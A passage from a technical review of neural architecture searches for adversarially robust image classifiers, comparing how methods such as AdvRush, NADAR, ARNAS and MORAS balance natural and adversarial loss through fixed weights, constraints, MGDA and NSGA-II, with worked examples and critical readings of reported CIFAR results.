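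Mok and colleagues also tried updating the architecture with an adversarial loss instead of the curvature penalty. After identical adversarial training, the best architecture from these searches reached 48.8% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 53.1% for AdvRush, and its natural accuracy was about 4 points lower. They suspect that the two levels of the search work against each other when the weights fit unaltered images and the architecture fits attacked ones. But when they trained the supernet's weights on attacked images too, the result was no better, at 46.9%, which counts against that explanation.

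Ou and colleagues prefer adversarial loss to such proxies. They point out that RACL links the Lipschitz constant to robustness through a spectral norm that is itself an estimate, and that AdvRush also approximates its curvature measure. However, the experiment in *AdvRush* shows that searching with a direct measure can still produce worse architectures, at least with that supernet and search procedure.

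### Outputs on natural and perturbed images

In *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) propose RNAS, which runs 10 steps of PGD to find the perturbation that changes the supernet's output most, then adds the size of that change to the natural loss. This sum is close to the TRADES loss, but RNAS uses it to update both the architecture and the weights. They set $\lambda$ to 1.0 and report no other values.

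The PGD steps make the search slow, at 4.3 GPU days. In a second version, Zhu and colleagues cut this to 0.5 GPU days by replacing PGD with random noise of the same maximum size. They reason that robust networks should be insensitive to noise as well. After adversarial training, the architecture from the PGD version reached 52.7% accuracy under PGD-20, and the one from the noise version reached 47.5%. The ordinary DARTS architecture, found with no robustness term, reached 50.5%.

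A linear classifier shows why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. Suppose it puts equal weight on all 3,072 input values. The effects of an attacker's changes all add up, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel. The typical change in the output from noise is only about 1/96 of the worst case. A search that penalises sensitivity to noise therefore measures something much weaker than sensitivity to attack.

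### Handling one objective after the other

Some searches start with only one of the two losses. AdvRush runs for 60 epochs and uses the natural loss alone for the first 50 because, according to Mok and colleagues, the loss surface of a randomly initialised supernet contains no useful information about robustness. RNAS has a similar warm-up of 15 epochs out of 50. The long warm-up in AdvRush probably affects the balance between the losses as well as stability, because the architecture parameters have already moved towards natural accuracy when the penalty is added, and only ten epochs remain to change them. DSARA, by Ou and colleagues, lowers the adversarial loss alone at first and then both losses together.

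Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Architecture Dilation for Adversarial Robustness*, separate the objectives further. Their method, NADAR, starts from a backbone, a complete network that already has good natural accuracy. It attaches a new cell to each block of the backbone and adds the two outputs together. The search designs only the new cells, and it does so by lowering the adversarial loss under a condition:

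$$\min_{\alpha}\ L^{adv}_{val}(\text{backbone} + \text{cells}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L^{nat}_{val}(\text{backbone} + \text{cells}) \le L^{nat}_{val}(\text{backbone})$$

A multiplier enforces the condition, as in RACL. If the backbone has a natural loss of 0.40 and the extended network has 0.45, the violation is 0.05, and the multiplier on natural loss rises by $\rho \times 0.05$ at every step until the gap closes. The weight on natural loss adapts during the search, but $\rho$ is again fixed. To keep the new cells small, the search also multiplies the adversarial loss by a factor that grows with the amount of computation in them.

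For two-class problems, Li and colleagues prove that the extended network's natural error is at most the backbone's error plus the average of $e^{-h_b h_d}$, where $h_b$ and $h_d$ are the outputs of the backbone and the new cells. This added term is small when the two outputs strongly agree, which motivates the condition. The bound is loose, since it allows the error to rise by 100 percentage points even when the new cells always output zero and so change nothing.

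NADAR added cells with 4.4 million parameters to a backbone with 46.2 million. After PGD-7 adversarial training, it reached 86.2% natural accuracy and 53.4% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the backbone alone trained the same way. The condition on natural loss applies only during the search, since the final training uses only attacked images. NADAR did not preserve the 95.0% natural accuracy that the backbone had after ordinary training.

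Li and colleagues stress the ratio of about 7.4 points of robust accuracy gained for each point of natural accuracy lost. When they compared published TRADES results on the same backbone, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 gained only 2.0 points for each point lost. The two ratios have different starting points, however. TRADES with $\beta = 1$ already had 88.6% natural accuracy and 48.9% accuracy under PGD-20, both higher than the PGD-7 baseline, with no extra parameters.

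The test of the condition itself is more informative. Adding it to the search raised the resulting networks' natural accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0% and their accuracy under PGD-20 from 48.5% to 53.2%, so holding natural loss down during the search helped robust accuracy even more than natural accuracy. Results varied between runs by about half a point or less, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

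### A search that leaves natural loss out

The RobNet search by Guo and colleagues is the extreme case in which natural loss has no weight. They ranked the architectures sampled from their supernet only by accuracy under PGD. The largest of the three networks they built from one repeated cell has 6.9 million parameters and reached 78.6% natural accuracy and 49.4% accuracy under PGD-20. DenseNet-121, a hand-designed network of nearly the same size, reached 82.7% and 47.9% after the same training. The RobNet network was therefore 1.5 points more accurate under PGD-20 but about 4 points less accurate on natural images.

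Some of the drop in natural accuracy came from the network's small size. When Guo and colleagues enlarged it to 33 million parameters, natural accuracy rose to 85.7%, close to the 86.4% of a hand-designed network of similar size, and robust accuracy was 3.4 points higher than that network's. Another version, in which every cell could have its own design, reached 82.8% natural and 52.7% robust accuracy with 5.5 million parameters. For this version, they first discarded candidates whose internal features differed too much between natural and perturbed images. In the deeper cells, a larger difference went with a larger gap between natural and robust accuracy, so natural images did play a small part in the choice.

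### How much the weight matters

Only the papers on AdvRush and RACL report what happens when the setting changes. This table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training, under PGD-20 for AdvRush and PGD-10 for RACL:

| Search | Setting | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRush | $\lambda = 0.001$ | 85.7% | 52.7% |
| AdvRush | $\lambda = 0.005$ | 85.7% | 52.9% |
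| AdvRush | $\lambda = 0.01$ (chosen) | 87.3% | 53.1% |
| AdvRush | $\lambda = 0.02$ | 83.2% | 53.4% |
| AdvRush | $\lambda = 0.1$ | 83.0% | 53.7% |
| RACL | $\rho = 0.0001$ | 85.2% | 45.5% |
| RACL | $\rho = 0.001$ (chosen) | 83.9% | 53.3% |
| RACL | $\rho = 0.01$ | 78.7% | 51.2% |

For AdvRush, a hundredfold increase in $\lambda$ raised robust accuracy by only one point. Natural accuracy dropped by about 4 points as $\lambda$ rose from 0.01 to 0.02, then changed little. At 0.1 the penalty was so large that the supernet's natural loss rose sharply during the search. Mok and colleagues conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to $\lambda$ as long as it is small, and every setting did give higher robust accuracy than the architectures they tested from other methods.

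That conclusion fits robust accuracy better than natural accuracy, and it is based on one architecture for each value of $\lambda$. Natural accuracy rose by 1.6 points when $\lambda$ went from 0.005 to 0.01, although a heavier weight on robustness should lower it, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

RACL is more sensitive to its settings. A $\rho$ ten times smaller than the chosen value lowered robust accuracy by almost 8 points, and one ten times larger lowered both natural and robust accuracy. Lowering the required confidence in the Lipschitz bound from 90% to 70% also reduced natural accuracy to 82.2% and robust accuracy to 51.2%. Finding a good setting means repeating the search and the adversarial training several times, which takes more compute than the quoted search figures.

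A weight that works in one setup may not work in another. Mok and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$ because it matched the sizes of two quantities on CIFAR-10 with one supernet. Those sizes change with a different dataset or robustness term, so the same $\lambda$ gives a different balance.

### Compromises that no weight selects

Even a researcher who could try every possible $\lambda$ would miss some good architectures. Take three invented candidates with these losses:

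| Network | Natural loss | Adversarial loss | Sum, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Sum, $\lambda = 0.75$ | Sum, $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.880 | 1.600 | 2.800 |
| B | 0.60 | 1.45 | 1.035 | 1.688 | 2.775 |
| C | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.060 | 1.600 | 2.500 |

All three are on the Pareto front, since each step from A to B to C raises natural loss and lowers adversarial loss. But B never has the lowest sum. It beats A only if

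$$0.60 + 1.45\lambda < 0.40 + 1.60\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > 1.33$$

and it beats C only if

$$0.60 + 1.45\lambda < 0.70 + 1.20\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda < 0.4$$

No number satisfies both conditions. A wins for every $\lambda$ below 0.75 and C for every $\lambda$ above it.

A graph with natural loss on the horizontal axis and adversarial loss on the vertical axis shows why no fixed weight selects B. At B's natural loss of 0.60, the straight line from A to C is at an adversarial loss of 1.33. B's adversarial loss is 1.45, so B lies above the line. A weighted sum can select only networks on the lower-left edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points, and B is inside it. DARTS mixes operations continuously, so its supernet passes through many more than three points, but a weighted sum still skips the parts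 of the front that bulge away from the lower-left corner.

This also makes the choice respond unevenly to $\lambda$. In the example, raising $\lambda$ from 0.74 to 0.76 switches the choice from A to C and increases natural loss by 0.3, while raising it from 0.76 to 100 changes nothing. Such a jump would produce a sudden fall in natural accuracy followed by a flat stretch, like the one in AdvRush's results, though with single runs the pattern could also be due to chance.

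A search can select B if it limits one loss instead of adding the two. If the researcher allows a natural loss of at most 0.65 and then minimises adversarial loss, the limit excludes C, and B has a lower adversarial loss than A. NADAR's condition has this form, with the backbone's natural loss as the limit. Gambella and colleagues describe a similar method for searches that trade accuracy against hardware cost, in which accuracy is an objective but every design must also meet a minimum accuracy. The researcher still has to choose a number, but a maximum natural loss is easier to relate to an application's needs than a weight that trades a loss against a curvature.

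## How can a search set the weight automatically at each step?

A fixed weight does not adjust as the two losses and their gradients change. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead calculates a new weight before every update of the architecture. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) presents it as a general method, which was later used in three architecture searches, E2RNAS, DSARA and ARNAS.

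### The shortest mixture of two gradients

At each step the search computes two gradients with respect to the architecture parameters $\alpha$, which are $g_{nat}$ for the natural loss and $g_{adv}$ for the adversarial loss. MGDA looks at every mixture $\gamma g_{nat} + (1-\gamma) g_{adv}$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and picks the shortest:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{0 \le \gamma \le 1} \big\|\gamma g_{nat} + (1-\gamma) g_{adv}\big\|^2$$

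The squared length is a quadratic function of $\gamma$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the weight directly:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{(g_{adv} - g_{nat}) \cdot g_{adv}}{\|g_{nat} - g_{adv}\|^2}$$

MGDA sets a result below 0 to 0 and a result above 1 to 1. The search then moves $\alpha$ a small distance in the direction opposite to the mixture $d$.

Take $g_{nat} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{adv} = (-1, 2)$, which disagree about the first parameter. The numerator is $(-4, 1) \cdot (-1, 2) = 6$ and the denominator is $16 + 1 = 17$, so the natural gradient gets a weight of 6/17, or about 0.35. The mixture is $d = (0.41, 1.65)$. For a small step against $d$, each loss falls at a rate equal to the dot product of its own gradient with $d$:

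$$g_{nat} \cdot d = 3(0.41) + 1(1.65) \approx 2.88 \qquad g_{adv} \cdot d = -1(0.41) + 2(1.65) \approx 2.88$$

A step of size 0.1 therefore lowers both losses by about 0.29. The losses fall at the same rate because the line joining the tips of the two gradients is perpendicular to the shortest mixture, so both gradients have equal components along $d$.

The same geometry explains why the step lowers both losses in general. Since $d$ is the shortest mixture of the two gradients, moving from it towards either gradient $g$ cannot make it shorter, so $(g - d) \cdot d \ge 0$, or equivalently $g \cdot d \ge \|d\|^2$. A small step of size $\eta$ against $d$ therefore lowers each loss by at least about $\eta\|d\|^2$.

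When the gradients broadly agree, the formula can give a weight outside the range from 0 to 1, and MGDA then follows the shorter gradient alone. In the linear classifier with two features, the natural gradient was $(-0.267, -0.027)$ and the adversarial gradient was $(-0.250, +0.031)$. The formula gives the natural gradient a weight of about −0.7, which MGDA raises to 0. The step uses only the adversarial gradient but still lowers the natural loss.

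A fixed weight can also lower both losses. With the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, stepping against $g_{nat} + \lambda g_{adv}$ lowers both for any $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 10. But with $\lambda = 0.1$ the sum is $(2.9, 1.2)$, and a step against it raises the adversarial loss. The range of weights that lower both losses changes from step to step, and MGDA finds a weight inside it without a search over values of $\lambda$.

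### Where MGDA stops

If the gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(-1.5, -0.5)$, they point in opposite directions. Mixing them with weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives zero, so MGDA has no direction to follow and stops. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, call such a point Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, but a Pareto-stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) compares this to ordinary gradient descent, which can stop at a point that is not the lowest.

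A point is also Pareto-stationary if just one gradient is zero, because the shortest mixture then puts all the weight on that gradient. MGDA stops there even if the other loss could still fall a long way. Ta (2024) found that problems in which groups of agents learn together can have many weak stationary points, which make MGDA less effective, and linked this to shrinking gradients.

MGDA also gives no control over which compromise it reaches. Suppose a single parameter $t$ runs from 0 to $\pi/2$, the natural loss is $\sin t$ and the adversarial loss is $\cos t$. Raising $t$ always raises the natural loss and lowers the adversarial loss, so every value between the two limits is Pareto-stationary, and MGDA stays wherever it starts. Starting at $t = 0.5$ leaves the natural loss at 0.48 and the adversarial loss at 0.88, while starting at $t = 1.2$ leaves them at 0.93 and 0.36.

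On this problem, minimizing an equally weighted sum instead leads to losses of 0 and 1 from the first starting point and 1 and 0 from the second, because the front bulges away from the lower-left corner. MGDA can therefore reach compromises that no fixed weight selects, but which one it reaches depends on the starting point. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) reports that this dependence holds for MGDA in general, and that MGDA often learns much more slowly than other methods. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) reports that Lin and colleagues also observed that MGDA finds only one of many Pareto-optimal solutions.

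### From multi-task learning to E2RNAS

Sener and Koltun used MGDA to train one network on several tasks at once. In one test, the network had to identify two overlapping handwritten digits. Equal weights gave accuracies of 96.5% and 95.0% on the two digits, while MGDA gave 97.3% and 95.9%, the same as training a separate network for each digit. None of the fixed weights they tried did as well. The result is encouraging, but the two tasks conflicted less than they appeared to, since one network could do both as well as separate networks. Natural and adversarial loss may conflict more.

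*Effective, Efficient and Robust Neural Architecture Search* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2020) applied MGDA to architecture search in a method called E2RNAS. In the first version, MGDA balanced natural validation loss against the number of parameters, not adversarial loss, when updating $\alpha$. Robustness came in only through the supernet's weights, which were trained on images perturbed by a single attack step with a budget of 2/255.

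Yue and colleagues also tried equal weights instead of MGDA. At the same network size, MGDA gave a test error of 4.2% and an accuracy under PGD-10 of 9.6%, compared with 5.5% and 8.1% for equal weights. This is weak evidence that MGDA is better. Equal weights are an arbitrary baseline because a classification loss and a parameter count have different units. Also, neither network resisted attack, since both had under 10% accuracy at a quarter of the usual budget.

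E2RNAS also shows how a zero gradient can stall MGDA. To prevent very small networks, it replaces the parameter count with a constant whenever the count falls below a floor. The gradient of the size objective is then zero, so the formula gives that objective all the weight and $\alpha$ stops changing, whatever the natural loss. This follows from the algebra, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

In the later version, published under the same title, Yue, Lin and colleagues (2022) instead penalised the distance from a target size, which leaves a gradient on both sides of the target. They also added adversarial loss to the objectives for $\alpha$, alongside natural loss, size, compute and a loss on images from outside the training categories. No one-line formula gives the mixing weights for five gradients, so they used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the objective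 that a step along the current mixture would improve least. They no longer trained the supernet's weights on attacked images.

### DSARA

DSARA balances only the natural and adversarial losses. It updates $\alpha$ on adversarial loss alone for 20 epochs and uses MGDA on both losses for another 10. The supernet's weights train on adversarial loss throughout.

Ou and colleagues first tried using MGDA from the start of the search. The validation losses fell smoothly, but the resulting networks tested poorly. They suspected the cause was the gap between the supernet and the final network, a known weakness of DARTS-style searches, so they used MGDA only for fine-tuning. They also planned to return to an earlier architecture if test performance dropped sharply. If "test performance" means accuracy on the benchmark's test images, the reported results are somewhat optimistic.

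The second-stage fine-tuning can't have changed much. An epoch has about 390 updates of $\alpha$, and the Adam optimiser moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per update. With a learning rate of 0.00005, ten epochs can shift a parameter by about 0.2, compared with about 2.3 in the first stage. The second stage could change which operation is selected only if two candidates were nearly tied.

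### ARNAS step by step

ARNAS drops the separate first stage and uses MGDA for all 50 epochs. As in DARTS, $\omega$ and $\alpha$ use separate halves of the training images. Each round goes as follows:

1. The search takes a batch from the first half, runs PGD-7 on it with a budget of 8/255, and updates $\omega$ to lower the adversarial loss.
2. It takes a batch from the second half and computes the natural loss. It then attacks the same images with PGD-7, computes the adversarial loss, and multiplies it by 0.1.
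3. It computes the gradient of each loss with respect to $\alpha$, using the one-step look-ahead from DARTS.
4. It puts the two gradients into the formula for $\gamma^*$ and mixes them.
5. It passes the mixture to Adam, which updates $\alpha$.

Only $\alpha$ ever responds to natural loss, since the final training also uses only attacked images.

Ou and colleagues say that MGDA adds no compute, because the search can store the two gradients and reuse them. That looks optimistic for the look-ahead, which needs a separate correction for each loss, whereas a fixed sum needs only one. *TRNAS* avoids adversarial training during the search by scoring networks from their untrained weights.

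### What the factor of 0.1 does

ARNAS still has a number that someone must choose, the factor of 0.1 on the adversarial loss. In a weighted sum, such a factor would reduce the influence of adversarial loss. In MGDA it does the opposite, because the shortest mixture lies close to the shorter gradient. The table applies the formula to the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and its last two columns give the rates at which the original, unscaled losses fall:

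| Factor on adversarial loss | Weight on natural gradient | Direction $d$ | Fall in natural loss | Fall in adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | (0.41, 1.65) | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | (−0.05, 0.21) | 0.05 | 0.48 |

The factor reduces the angle between the direction and the adversarial gradient from 41 degrees to 12. A weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.1$ would be only 4 degrees from the natural gradient.

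Whenever both gradients get some weight, MGDA makes the scaled losses fall at the same rate, so the true adversarial loss falls ten times as fast as the natural loss. The scaling factor also makes it easier for the natural gradient to get zero weight. This happens when its component along the adversarial gradient is at least a tenth of the adversarial gradient's length, rather than at least the full length without the factor. ARNAS is therefore closer to a search on adversarial loss alone than its description suggests, and natural loss mainly restrains the search when the two losses conflict.

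These are calculations from the published settings, and Ou and colleagues report no test of other factors. One remedy is to normalise the gradients first. Dividing each gradient by its length, for example, would cancel any constant factor. LibMTL, a code library for multi-task learning, offers several ways to normalise gradients in its version of MGDA but uses none by default.

### Why both losses may not fall

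The guarantee that both losses fall applies to a small step straight against $d$, but ARNAS passes $d$ to Adam. Adam divides each coordinate of $d$ by its recent typical size, so parameters with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. At the first step, every parameter moves by the full learning rate $\eta$, and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction.

With the factor of 0.1, the direction in the example is $(-0.05, 0.21)$, so Adam's first step raises the first parameter by $\eta$ and lowers the second by $\eta$. The adversarial loss falls by $3\eta$, but the natural loss rises by $3\eta - \eta = 2\eta$. Without the factor, the direction is $(0.41, 1.65)$, and Adam's first step lowers both losses. Adam can therefore break the guarantee, but does not always do so. On later steps, Adam also mixes in earlier directions, which may no longer lower both losses.

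Each gradient also comes from one batch of images, so even an exact step is sure to help only on that batch. *A stochastic multiple gradient descent algorithm* proves that a version of MGDA converges when the losses are averages over random samples, but not that each step helps. The weights $\omega$ also change between updates of $\alpha$, and since they train only on attacked images, those changes can raise the natural loss. Finally, the guarantee covers the supernet, not the trimmed network that people would use.

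### How much MGDA added

The DSARA paper compares several searches. Each of the resulting networks had adversarial training before testing on CIFAR-10:

| Search space | Losses used to update $\alpha$ | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Adversarial only | 83.51% | 53.98% |
| Conventional | Adversarial, then both with MGDA | 83.16% | 51.82% |
| New | Adversarial only | 85.23% | 53.99% |
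| New | Adversarial, then a plain sum | 85.04% | 53.72% |
| New | Adversarial, then both with MGDA | 85.92% | 55.87% |

In the new search space, MGDA beat the plain sum by 0.9 points in natural accuracy and 2.2 points in accuracy under PGD-20. It beat the search on adversarial loss alone by 0.7 and 1.9 points. But in the conventional space, MGDA did worse than adversarial loss alone, by 0.4 and 2.2 points. Ou and colleagues suggest that the two-stage search may need the new space. Since the paper reports only one result for each setting, differences of about two points in opposite directions could also be due to chance.

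The ARNAS paper repeats the comparison between MGDA and a fixed weight with the same natural accuracies, 85.04% and 85.92%. Its network also has the same size and compute as DSARA's, and the same CIFAR-10 results under every attack to two decimal places. The two searches used different schedules, attack budgets and factors, so independent runs would be very unlikely to match this closely. The papers probably report the same trained network. If so, its accuracy is not evidence that using MGDA throughout works as well as using it only at the end, and the earlier finding that MGDA from the start tested poorly remains unexplained.

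### The search space

Networks in the DARTS space repeat one normal cell, apart from two reduction cells that halve the image resolution and divide the network into thirds. ARNAS uses one design, the Accurate Cell, for the first two thirds and a separate design, the Robust Cell, for the last third. The search builds both from the same set of operations, so the names refer only to the cells' positions in the network.

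ARNAS also changes the number of filters, which sets how many feature maps each layer produces. The usual design doubles it at both reduction cells, a ratio of 1:2:4. ARNAS doubles it only once, a ratio of 1:2:2. Ou and colleagues compared these choices with separate searches:

| Thirds that share a cell design | Filter ratio | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (ARNAS) | 1:2:2 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
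| Second and third | 1:2:2 | 81.71% | 52.51% |
| First and third | 1:2:2 | 80.36% | 50.74% |
| First and second | 1:2:3 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
| First and second | 1:2:4 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
| All three (conventional) | 1:2:4 | 83.16% | 51.82% |

Switching from the conventional search space to the new one raised natural accuracy by 2.76 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 4.05. The paper's text gives gains of 2.23 and 2.78 points, which do not match its table. By either set of figures, changing the search space made more difference than replacing the plain sum with MGDA. But when the search used adversarial loss alone, the new space raised natural accuracy by 1.7 points and left robust accuracy unchanged, so its effect on robustness depends on the search.

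Most of the improvement seems to come from changing the filter ratio. With the 1:2:4 ratio, giving the last third its own design barely changed natural accuracy or accuracy under PGD-20. Changing the ratio to 1:2:2 then added 2.9 points of natural accuracy and 3.5 points under PGD-20. The table doesn't include a single shared design with the 1:2:2 ratio, so we can't tell whether the last third needs its own design.

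Ou and colleagues also ran the search with four random seeds and examined 40 of the resulting architectures. The Accurate Cells mostly used separable convolutions, which filter each feature map separately and then combine the results. The Robust Cells mostly used dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps, and no skip connections. Ou and colleagues argue that the dilated filters have fewer parameters and so react less to perturbations. The placement results distinguish the two roles less clearly, since moving the separate cell to another third lowered both natural and robust accuracy.

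### The compute behind the result

The ARNAS network has 4.5 million parameters, similar to other searched networks, but needs 1.27 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) to classify an image. A RobNet network has the next highest count in the paper's comparison, at 0.80 billion, and DARTS needs 0.55 billion.

The difference comes from the filter ratio. A convolution applies the same weights at every position of its input, and on CIFAR-10 the first third of the network has 32 × 32 positions while the last has 8 × 8. A parameter in the first third is therefore used in 16 times as many operations as one in the last. DARTS networks usually have 36, 72 and 144 filters in the three parts, and ARNAS has 64, 128 and 128. If a layer's parameters grow with the square of its filter count, ARNAS should have about 1.35 times the parameters of DARTS and 2.4 times the compute, which is close to the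 reported 1.36 and 2.3 times.

Ou and colleagues infer from this that compute, as well as the number of parameters, affects robustness. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to credit the search for the network's lead over its rivals under attack. Changing the filter ratio changes a network's size, its compute or both, so part of the gain from the new search space may come from extra compute. A fair test would give the conventional space the same amount. In *LRNAS*, which shares two authors with ARNAS, Feng, Lv and colleagues instead look for small robust networks, on the grounds that robustness often requires a larger network.

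## How can a search return a range of compromises instead of one?

A search with a fixed weight or MGDA returns one architecture. To get another compromise, the researcher has to change the weight or starting point and search again. An evolutionary search keeps a population of architectures, so a single run can return several compromises. Most evolutionary searches for robust networks use NSGA-II, the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, which dates from 2002.

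### How NSGA-II works

The algorithm needs each architecture in the form of a list of numbers. Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, describe each node of a cell with two pairs of integers. The pairs (0, 0) and (5, 1), for example, mean "apply max pooling to node 0, apply a dilated convolution to node 1, and add the results". The search then runs as follows:

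1. It creates $N$ random architectures and scores each one on natural and robust accuracy.
2. It picks parents by tournament, drawing a few architectures at random and taking the best of them.
3. It makes $N$ children. Crossover gives a child some parts from each parent, and mutation changes a small part at random, such as one operation.
4. It scores the children.
5. It merges parents and children, sorts all $2N$, and keeps the best $N$.

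Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a set number of generations. Step 5 sorts the networks by Pareto dominance. Networks that no other network dominates form the first front. The algorithm sets them aside, and the networks that nothing dominates among the rest form the second front, and so on. It then keeps whole fronts, best first, until the next one no longer fits in the population.

To choose within that last front, NSGA-II uses the crowding distance, which measures how far apart a network's two neighbours on the front are. With the front ordered from highest to lowest natural accuracy $n$, and $r$ for robust accuracy, network $i$ has the distance

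$$d_i = \frac{n_{i-1} - n_{i+1}}{n_{max} - n_{min}} + \frac{r_{i+1} - r_{i-1}}{r_{max} - r_{min}}$$

The networks at the two ends get an infinite distance, so the algorithm keeps them first. Here is one round with five invented networks and room for three:

| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Front | Crowding distance | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 44% | 1 | Infinite | Yes |
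| B | 89% | 47% | 1 | 5/8 + 5/10 = 1.13 | No |
| C | 85% | 49% | 1 | 7/8 + 7/10 = 1.58 | Yes |
| D | 82% | 54% | 1 | Infinite | Yes |
| E | 84% | 47% | 2 | Not needed | No |

B and C both dominate E, so the sorting eliminates E. Four networks remain for three places, and the sorting drops B only to keep the survivors spread out, since B is close to A. A weighted sum could select B but would never select C.

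After the last generation, a person chooses a network from the front. If an application needs at least 85% natural accuracy, the choice here is C, which has the highest robust accuracy of the networks that reach that threshold.

### MORAS and its randomly drawn attack

MORAS, a search by Liu and Jin, has two objectives. One is natural error, and the other is meant to reflect robustness to five attacks: FGSM, FGSM from a random starting point, PGD-7, PGD-7 without the random start (called BIM), and FGSM images made against a separate network. Running all five on every candidate would take too long, so the search picks one at random for each.

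Since some attacks are stronger than others, Liu and Jin first measured the errors of 18 hand-designed networks under each attack. The search subtracts the mean of those errors from a candidate's error and divides by their standard deviation. For example, if the hand-designed networks average 62% error under PGD-7 with a standard deviation of 2 points, a candidate with 61% error scores −0.5. If they average 58% under FGSM with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate with 57% error scores −0.25. Lower scores are better, so the first candidate counts as more robust despite its higher error.

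MORAS evaluated 30 networks in each of 50 generations, or 1,500 in all. It trained each network for 15 epochs on 10,000 images, using fast adversarial training with one attack step. In total, this training processed as many images as 4,500 epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

On CIFAR-10, the search returned four networks. After 30 epochs of identical training, the best of them reached an accuracy of 84.1% on natural images and 39.7% under PGD-7. A search on natural accuracy alone gave a network with 83.6% and 37.0%. The weakest of the four was worse than that network on both measures, with 83.3% and 36.2%.

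After 200 epochs, one MORAS network had 82.8% natural accuracy and 58.4% under PGD-20, ten points above a hand-designed network with the same training. Its accuracy was only one point lower under PGD-20 than under FGSM, whereas the accuracy of a RobNet network with the same natural accuracy fell by almost six. Such a small gap can mean that gradient-based attacks are failing to find the worst perturbations, so the lead needs a stricter test such as AutoAttack, which Liu and Jin did not run. It is also odd that the four networks kept about 74% accuracy under BIM but 38% under PGD-7, because the two attacks had the same budget, step size and number of steps, and a random start should not matter that much. If BIM was much weaker than intended, candidates evaluated with it received a score closer to natural accuracy than to robustness.

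A fixed set of attacked images avoids random draws. In *RoCo-NAS*, Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues tested every candidate on the same 9,791 adversarial images, made in advance against four well-known networks. This test is quick, but it measures only whether attacks on other networks carry over. An attacker who knows the chosen network can do more damage.

### Searching inside a supernet

TAM-NAS, Xie and colleagues' search for small networks, trains no candidates during the search because each one copies its weights from the supernet. Training the supernet took about 42 hours on one GPU (1,000 epochs of 2.5 minutes each). Scoring a candidate requires only an attack on some images and a count of parameters. NSGA-II sorts 100 networks in each of 20 generations. With size as a third objective, a less accurate network can stay on the Pareto front if it is smaller.

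The resulting networks have 1.7 to 2.2 million parameters, compared with 4.4 million for a RobNet network. Their natural accuracy is 77% to 80%, about the same as RobNet's, but their accuracy under PGD-20 is only 29% to 32%, while RobNet's is 48%.

Xie and colleagues also counted which blocks and layer widths appeared most often in their ten best networks, and built a new network from the most common choices. It reached 80.5% natural accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under PGD-20 with 2.15 million parameters. The best searched network reached 79.9% and 31.7% with 2.19 million, so the new one is better on all three objectives. The design rules they drew from the front were therefore useful, but the search had not found the best networks in its search space.

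Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022), in *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, combine a supernet with two estimates of an architecture's natural error and its error under FGSM. The faster, rougher estimate uses a fifth of the 10,000 validation images, and the slower one uses all of them. The search rarely runs the slower estimate. Instead, it trains a small model, called a surrogate, to predict the result from a description of the architecture. The surrogate starts with 200 scored architectures and gets ten more every 20 generations.

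The surrogate's prediction becomes a third objective alongside the two error rates that take little compute to measure. A network that scores poorly on those two can therefore survive if the surrogate predicts a low average error for it, which protects it against an unlucky sample of images. Because the prediction averages natural and adversarial error, this objective reintroduces a fixed, equal weighting of the two losses.

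Each search ran for three days, after about two days of supernet training. The search returned 91 networks with one type of surrogate and 43 with another. Rescoring them with the compute-intensive estimate left eight in each case. Searches that used only one kind of estimate ended with two to five networks.

After training from scratch with PGD-7, the 16 remaining networks reached 85.1% to 86.0% natural accuracy and 52.0% to 53.1% accuracy under PGD-20. Four networks from a search that used only the low-compute estimate reached 84.7% to 85.2% natural accuracy and 52.0% to 52.7% under PGD-20. The surrogate may have added about half a point of natural accuracy, but its effect on robust accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance. The 16 networks also offer little choice between compromises, since they differ by at most about one point on each measure.

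### Do the rankings survive retraining?

A front is useful only if its networks keep their relative positions once they are fully trained. MORAS allows a direct check. Liu and Jin ran one search on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, then trained the four networks from each search on all the training images. The table lists each set of four from most to least robust according to its own search, so every row holds two different networks:

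| Robustness rank in the search | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 PGD-7 | CIFAR-100 natural | CIFAR-100 PGD-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.9% | 37.7% | 59.8% | 16.1% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% | 16.1% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 59.8% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 38.3% | 60.0% | 16.4% |

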